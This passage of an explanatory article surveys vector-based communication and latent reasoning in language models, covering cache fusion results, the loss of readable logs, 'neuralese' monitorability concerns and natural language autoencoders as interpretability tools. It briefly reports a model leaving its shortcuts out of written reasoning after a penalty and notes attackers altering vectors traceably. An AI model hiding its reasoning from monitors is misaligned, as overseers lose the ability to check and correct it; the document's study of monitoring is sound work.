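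3. For each pair of layers, a trained network called a fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's: new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sharer's cache).
4. A learned gate turns this addition on or off for each layer.
5. The receiver writes the answer from the new cache.

The two models stay fixed while the fuser trains on 500,000 examples. Adding to the receiver's cache, rather than replacing it, is essential. When Fu, Min and colleagues replaced it with a converted version of the sharer's cache, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, compared with 48.0% for the full method.

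The main comparison paired a receiver of 0.6 billion parameters with a sharer of 0.5 billion. On one test, a question took 1,596 milliseconds when the sharer wrote an analysis in words and 445 milliseconds with the fuser. Writing the 80-token analysis took 1,312 milliseconds, while fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds.

Accuracy rose too, but most of the gain didn't come from the second model. These are averages over the same four tests.

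| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver with further training, no sharer | 41.5% |
| Receiver with the sharer's written analysis | 42.6% |
| Receiver fused with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver fused with the sharer | 48.0% |

Fusing the receiver with a copy of itself produced about 9.5 of the 11 points gained, even though the copy contains no information the receiver lacks. Using a different model added only 1.5. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the models exchanged text without any extra training. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training and additional computation rather than from richer communication.

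### A message about the wrong problem

One way to find out whether a receiver uses a message's content is to give it a message about a different problem. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with LatentMAS, which passes on the sender's cache without training an adapter. They split the effect on accuracy into two parts:

total effect = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message)

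The first part is the effect of receiving any message, and the second is the effect of its content. The table gives both in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Model and test | Total effect | Any message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
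| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On the MATH-500 competition problems, more than half of the gain remained when the message was about another problem. On GSM8K, which has easier arithmetic questions, the smaller model benefited from the right content but lost about as much from having a message at all. The total effect was therefore close to zero, which hides both the benefit and the loss.

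The samples are small. The MATH-500 results come from 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, with one run each, and the estimate of 1.9 points is statistically compatible with zero. The results still show that a higher score doesn't prove that the models are communicating.

Interlat does better on this test. When it was given vectors from another task, its success rate fell to roughly the level without a message, as its separation loss was meant to ensure. But adding white noise to the vectors barely changed a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on unseen tasks, which went from 57.5% to 57.2%. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a method that sends the cache from just one layer, which suggests that much of a full cache is unnecessary.

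### Vectors that only some models can use

Any language model can read "move the date to 220", but a vector has meaning only for the model that produced it or one trained to interpret it. Suppose one model represents "red" as [1, 0] and "large" as [0, 1], and another does the reverse. If the first sends [1, 0] to mean "red", the second receives a valid vector but interprets it as "large". Real models can also differ in vector length, number of layers and how they split text into tokens.

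Twelve of the methods in Liu's survey assume that both agents use the same model, so they don't have to translate vectors between models. Cache-to-Cache handles different models by training a network called a fuser for each pair and direction. Eight models would need 56 fusers, just as eight file formats would need 56 direct converters. The fuser in the main comparison had 478 million trainable parameters, nearly as many as the receiving model. A company that updated one of its eight models might have to retrain 14 fusers.

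Researchers are reducing this burden. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates, without training, a rotation that maps one model's hidden states to another's inputs. In the example above, such a map would swap the two numbers. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) also avoids training and reports that the receiver starts its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) transfers caches between different model families without having the receiver process the prompt first, and reports better accuracy and speed than with text.

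These methods still require access to both models' internals, which Du and colleagues note that commercial services often don't provide. If the market's organisers and their printer use agents from different companies, the agents can exchange a JSON layout today but probably not a cache. Vectors therefore suit a team of agents that one company runs on its own machines.

### What disappears from the record

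A written exchange between agents also serves as a log. If the market poster advertises the wrong date, someone can search the messages for the point where "12 June" became "21 June". With vectors, the log would contain millions of numbers, and people might not be able to see the error until the layout was finished.

Security is harder too. Liu warns that vectors left over from another session, or altered by an attacker, could affect an agent's later work without leaving a readable trace. A digital signature can show that nobody changed a message on the way, but a properly signed message may still be harmful. Liu suggests that agents send a short readable statement with the vectors and use cryptography to tie the two together. But the cryptography can't show that the statement describes the vectors accurately, which would require a test of meaning.

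### Reasoning without writing it down

A single model can also use vectors in place of words while it reasons. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how a model called COCONUT does this. Instead of adding a token to its text at each step, it takes the hidden state itself as the next input:

h(t) = F(question, e(1), …, e(t))

e(t + 1) = g(h(t))

F is the model, h(t) is its hidden state after step t, and g either leaves the state unchanged or adjusts it to serve as an input. The model runs a fixed number of these steps, which nobody can read, and then writes its answer in words.

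*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes latent reasoning methods that generate vectors one at a time, methods that refine a whole set together, and methods that do more work within the model's hidden states without producing separate thoughts. A model that reasons in vectors doesn't have to settle on one option at each step, which could help when several look promising. According to Du and colleagues, however, earlier work often reported lower accuracy for latent reasoning than for training on written reasoning.

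The subject became a public controversy in September 2026. Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) describes a report in The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that calls the technique "recurrent depth". In general, a recurrent-depth model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it picks each token. It can still write out its reasoning, but it does more of its computation internally, between tokens.

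The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The concern is that companies could lose a useful check. Linch (2026) explains in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that when a model has to write its intermediate results in ordinary language, people and weaker, more trusted models can read them. Dragan and Popa say that Google doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning, and they illustrate the reason with an accidental penalty that led a model to leave its shortcuts out of the text more often. Moving the reasoning into vectors would remove this imperfect record and make developers depend more on tools that interpret hidden states.

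### Turning hidden states back into words

The most direct of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one hidden state, h, and writes a short description of it.
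2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce h.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the reproduction close to the original.

The standard score is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the hidden states)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average hidden state. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

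The descriptions have helped people find problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were causally relevant. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the hidden state. At a suitable strength, the edit changed the rhyme about half the time.

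But the descriptions often include false details, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction score can't rule out such errors. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "plums" when the hidden state represents oranges, and the reconstructor has learned to read "plums" as oranges. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the text would mislead every human reader.

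Denamganaï instead tested whether a reader can use the description to pick a true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. The measure is

gain = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

where the baseline comes from giving the reader shuffled evidence. A language model reading the descriptions gained 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for the other. With the conversation itself, it gained 92% to 100%. Readers were much better at recognising which conversation a description came from, so the descriptions identify the topic more reliably than the facts.

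People can read the conversation directly in that test, so they wouldn't need the descriptions to check it. The descriptions would be most useful for facts about the model's processing that no text reveals. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether they showed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the hidden state, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

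Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, got more encouraging results with other kinds of hidden information. They tested whether the small model Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text. The descriptions brought out information that was in the model's hidden states but didn't appear in its direct answers.

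Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones during a short final stage of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Their changes didn't improve detection of misleading hints, and longer training worsened some other scores even as reconstruction improved.

These tools give people some access to vectors, but they are a poor substitute for a written record. They also take too much compute to run on every token of a long exchange. Each autoencoder is trained for one model, so a message that combines the caches of two models could need its own autoencoder.

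### Speech with and without a transcript

Developers of voice assistants face a similar choice. A chained system transcribes the user's speech, passes the text to a language model and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. A direct speech model takes in sound and produces sound, with only vectors in between.

If an organiser says "the date should be red" in a doubtful tone, the transcript drops the doubt. A chained assistant, which works from the transcript, may therefore change the colour, while a direct model, which works from the audio, could detect the tone and ask. But if the assistant puts plumes on the fruit stall when the organiser asked for plums, the chained system's transcript shows whether it misheard the word, while a direct model leaves less evidence of the cause.

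When OpenAI introduced the direct route in GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported an average delay of 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.8 and 5.4 seconds for its earlier chained systems. Chained systems can reduce their delay by starting each stage before the previous one has finished.

Direct speech reduced accuracy. In December 2024, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-4o answered 92% of a set of reasoning questions correctly in text but only 66% when it listened and spoke directly. A chain built around the same model was almost as accurate as the text version. OpenAI's next direct model, gpt-realtime, reached 83% on the spoken questions in August 2025, so the gap was narrowing.

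A speech model can also produce some text without waiting for a full transcript. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, predicts the words of its reply just before the matching sound and still responds in about 0.2 seconds. Kyutai found that predicting the words first improved the quality of what Moshi said. People can inspect the text, but it records only Moshi's side of the conversation and doesn't show its tone of voice.
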